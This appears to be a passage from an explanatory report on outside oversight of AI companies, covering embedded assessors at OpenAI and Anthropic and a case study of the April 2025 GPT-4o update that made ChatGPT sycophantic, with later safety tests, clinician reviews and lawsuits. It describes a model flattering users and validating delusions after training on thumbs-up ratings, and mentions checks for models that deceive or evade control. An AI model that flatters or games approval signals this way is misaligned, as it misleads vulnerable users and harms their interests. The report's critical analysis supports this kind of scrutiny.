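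OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can look only at narrow topics and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She adds that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, who could point out what the assessors are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

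OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, but thinks that it falls well short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

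Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's first report from inside Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Without that access, they could hardly have reached this conclusion with as much evidence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors.

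For that report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it announced in October allow redactions only in narrow categories. The work had begun in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. Later reports should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate concerns. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed end dates, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

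The embedded assessors are mainly AI specialists rather than clinicians or lawyers. At OpenAI, they are studying whether models deceive people or evade control, and whether the company's tests and monitors would detect this. With access to the right records, they could find out whether a physician had reported ChatGPT Health's advice on asthma before launch and what OpenAI did about it, but they would need a doctor to judge whether the advice was wrong.

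## GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness: testers' doubts and the release decision

OpenAI decides for itself what to do with findings from outside and internal testers. In April 2025, some of its staff had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become sycophantic.

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them in ways that sacrifice the truth or the users' own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. In the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that a user mockingly asked the updated model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. That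 reply was harmless, but the same tendency is dangerous if the user believes that strangers are controlling their thoughts, or wants approval for stopping their medication.

### How the update changed the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

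For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A person whose business plan gets praise may well click thumbs-up, even if criticism would have saved them money. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

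OpenAI then checked the new version in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough for release |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
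| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these was a dedicated test for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

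The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well. Including more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

### What the testers said

The testers were experienced model designers rather than clinicians or other outside practitioners. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

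Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

If OpenAI's account is right, the testers noticed a symptom without recognising the danger, and a psychiatrist working alongside them might have recognised it. If the employees' account is right, the testers had already identified the fault, so a psychiatrist could have helped mainly by explaining how serious it was. In both accounts, unlike in the MCAS case, the decision-makers knew about the doubts but gave more weight to users' favourable reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

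The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. If testers felt that most updates were slightly off, managers would have learned little from their doubts about this one. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had raised similar doubts, or how often they had been right.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

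Users exposed the fault quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations and many found it ridiculous. But the late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

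An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were not complaining; as with the hospital alerts that stopped appearing, the users most affected by the fault were poorly placed to report it. OpenAI could have looked for them in its records, but its investigators were then searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, not psychological distress.

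The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT, or how much sycophancy contributed.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It said it would publish the known limitations of each update.

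OpenAI kept at least part of the promise about testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, claims significant advances in reducing sycophancy. According to the card's figures, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. In early user tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

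Later releases provide mixed evidence on whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) discloses that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on tests of mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a larger decline among the default models released in August 2026. OpenAI tested them in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users at risk of self-harm. For the model offered to paying users, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's safety policies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, though versions from before June had done even worse. OpenAI released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in tests with real users.

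As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring result from users than to a worrying result from another kind of test. This time it was at least counting bad responses rather than measuring what people liked. But such responses are so rare that an A/B test can easily miss an increase. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, which would be 50 messages in a test of 100,000. If the old model mishandled 2% of them and the new one 6%, the expected number of bad responses would rise from one to three, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had warned that its early measurements of this kind had wide margins of error.

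The August 2026 document does not include a separate sycophancy test, though OpenAI may run one without publishing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. OpenAI introduced these tests mainly because of the model's hacking ability, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would now block the release of a flattering chatbot.

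OpenAI does not appear to have published any case in which testers' impressions alone stopped a ChatGPT update. It might not announce one, so its promise to give testers' judgement more weight is hard to check. The company also still had a strong incentive to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

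### The clinicians who helped in 2025

That same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on three problems: psychosis, mania and similar symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them to train the model and measure its performance. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies. Some of the clinicians wrote ideal answers, and some rated the safety of different models' answers.

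In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The improved model's reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down, and recommends talking to a professional or a friend.

Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the new version of GPT-5 and earlier models. OpenAI also used automated tests and estimates from real conversations.

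| Problem | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests: responses meeting OpenAI's standard, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Real conversations: estimated fall in substandard responses since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

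The automated tests suggest a much bigger improvement than the clinicians saw. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The two comparisons used different older models, which could explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that the same guides shaped both the training and the automated grading, and a model can learn to meet a written standard without satisfying every psychiatrist who reads its answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that AI models graded the tests, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly.

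The percentages in the clinicians' column are also relative. A 39% fall could take undesired responses from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

### How often the clinicians agreed

Clinicians rating the same response agreed on whether it was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. The strength of this agreement depends on how often they would agree by chance. If each clinician considered half the responses undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If each considered only 20% undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the kappa would be about 0.09 to 0.28. The physicians who set the correct urgency for the Mount Sinai cases reached a kappa of 0.90, but they had published guidelines to follow.

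Some of the disagreement probably comes from different views of good practice rather than carelessness. In the aircraft example, one psychiatrist might want the model to contradict the delusion at once, while another might want it to ask about the person's sleep and safety first. OpenAI has to choose one approach or accept both. A score of 97% therefore means the model nearly always follows OpenAI's choice, which some competent clinicians may still think is wrong.

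Disagreement among clinicians also limits what they could do before a release. If one clinician in four considers a response acceptable and the others consider it dangerous, the company needs a rule for deciding whether to launch. More clinicians would give a better estimate of how divided they are, but the company would still need the rule.

### Bringing clinicians in after the harm

The clinicians' work supports involving practitioners once a company knows what kind of failure to look for. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a clinician reading 10,000 random messages would expect to find one. Concentrating on difficult cases let the clinicians examine hundreds of relevant answers. Their contribution to the improvement is harder to determine because OpenAI changed the training and the tests at the same time.

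The work to improve the model's responses could have started earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology in 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." By spring 2025 OpenAI was already working with hundreds of physicians on health questions, but it did not release the improved model until 3 October, more than six months after the emails to Altman. OpenAI has said that deeply personal advice was not a primary focus before the April update.

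Outside tests broadly support the claim that the newer models were safer. In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab that took part, told the *Times* that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though the model still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

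A clinician who rates one answer at a time can miss the weakness in long conversations. Each reply may seem kind and reasonable while the conversation as a whole draws someone further into a delusion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a test with criteria set in consultation with mental health professionals outside OpenAI. The researchers turned published descriptions of patients with psychosis into first-person messages and collected responses to 16 of them from four leading models. Outsiders can inspect these criteria, but a test based on single messages would not reveal a gradual decline.

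OpenAI has since added simulated long conversations to its own tests and introduced a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI says this work currently covers the risk of harm to oneself or others, and that recognising danger that builds up slowly remains difficult.

### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. He had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March, before the April update. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought their case together with others from several counties. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), the order covered 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned.

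*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints, filed on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, expects its new cases to join the California proceeding over GPT-4o's design and release.

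These are allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o's sycophancy caused any of the injuries. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a separate case can continue, which lets the family try to prove its claims but doesn't establish that they are true. If OpenAI has to hand over internal messages in any of the GPT-4o cases, the Slack channel could show whether testers had named sycophancy before 24 April and who read their warnings.
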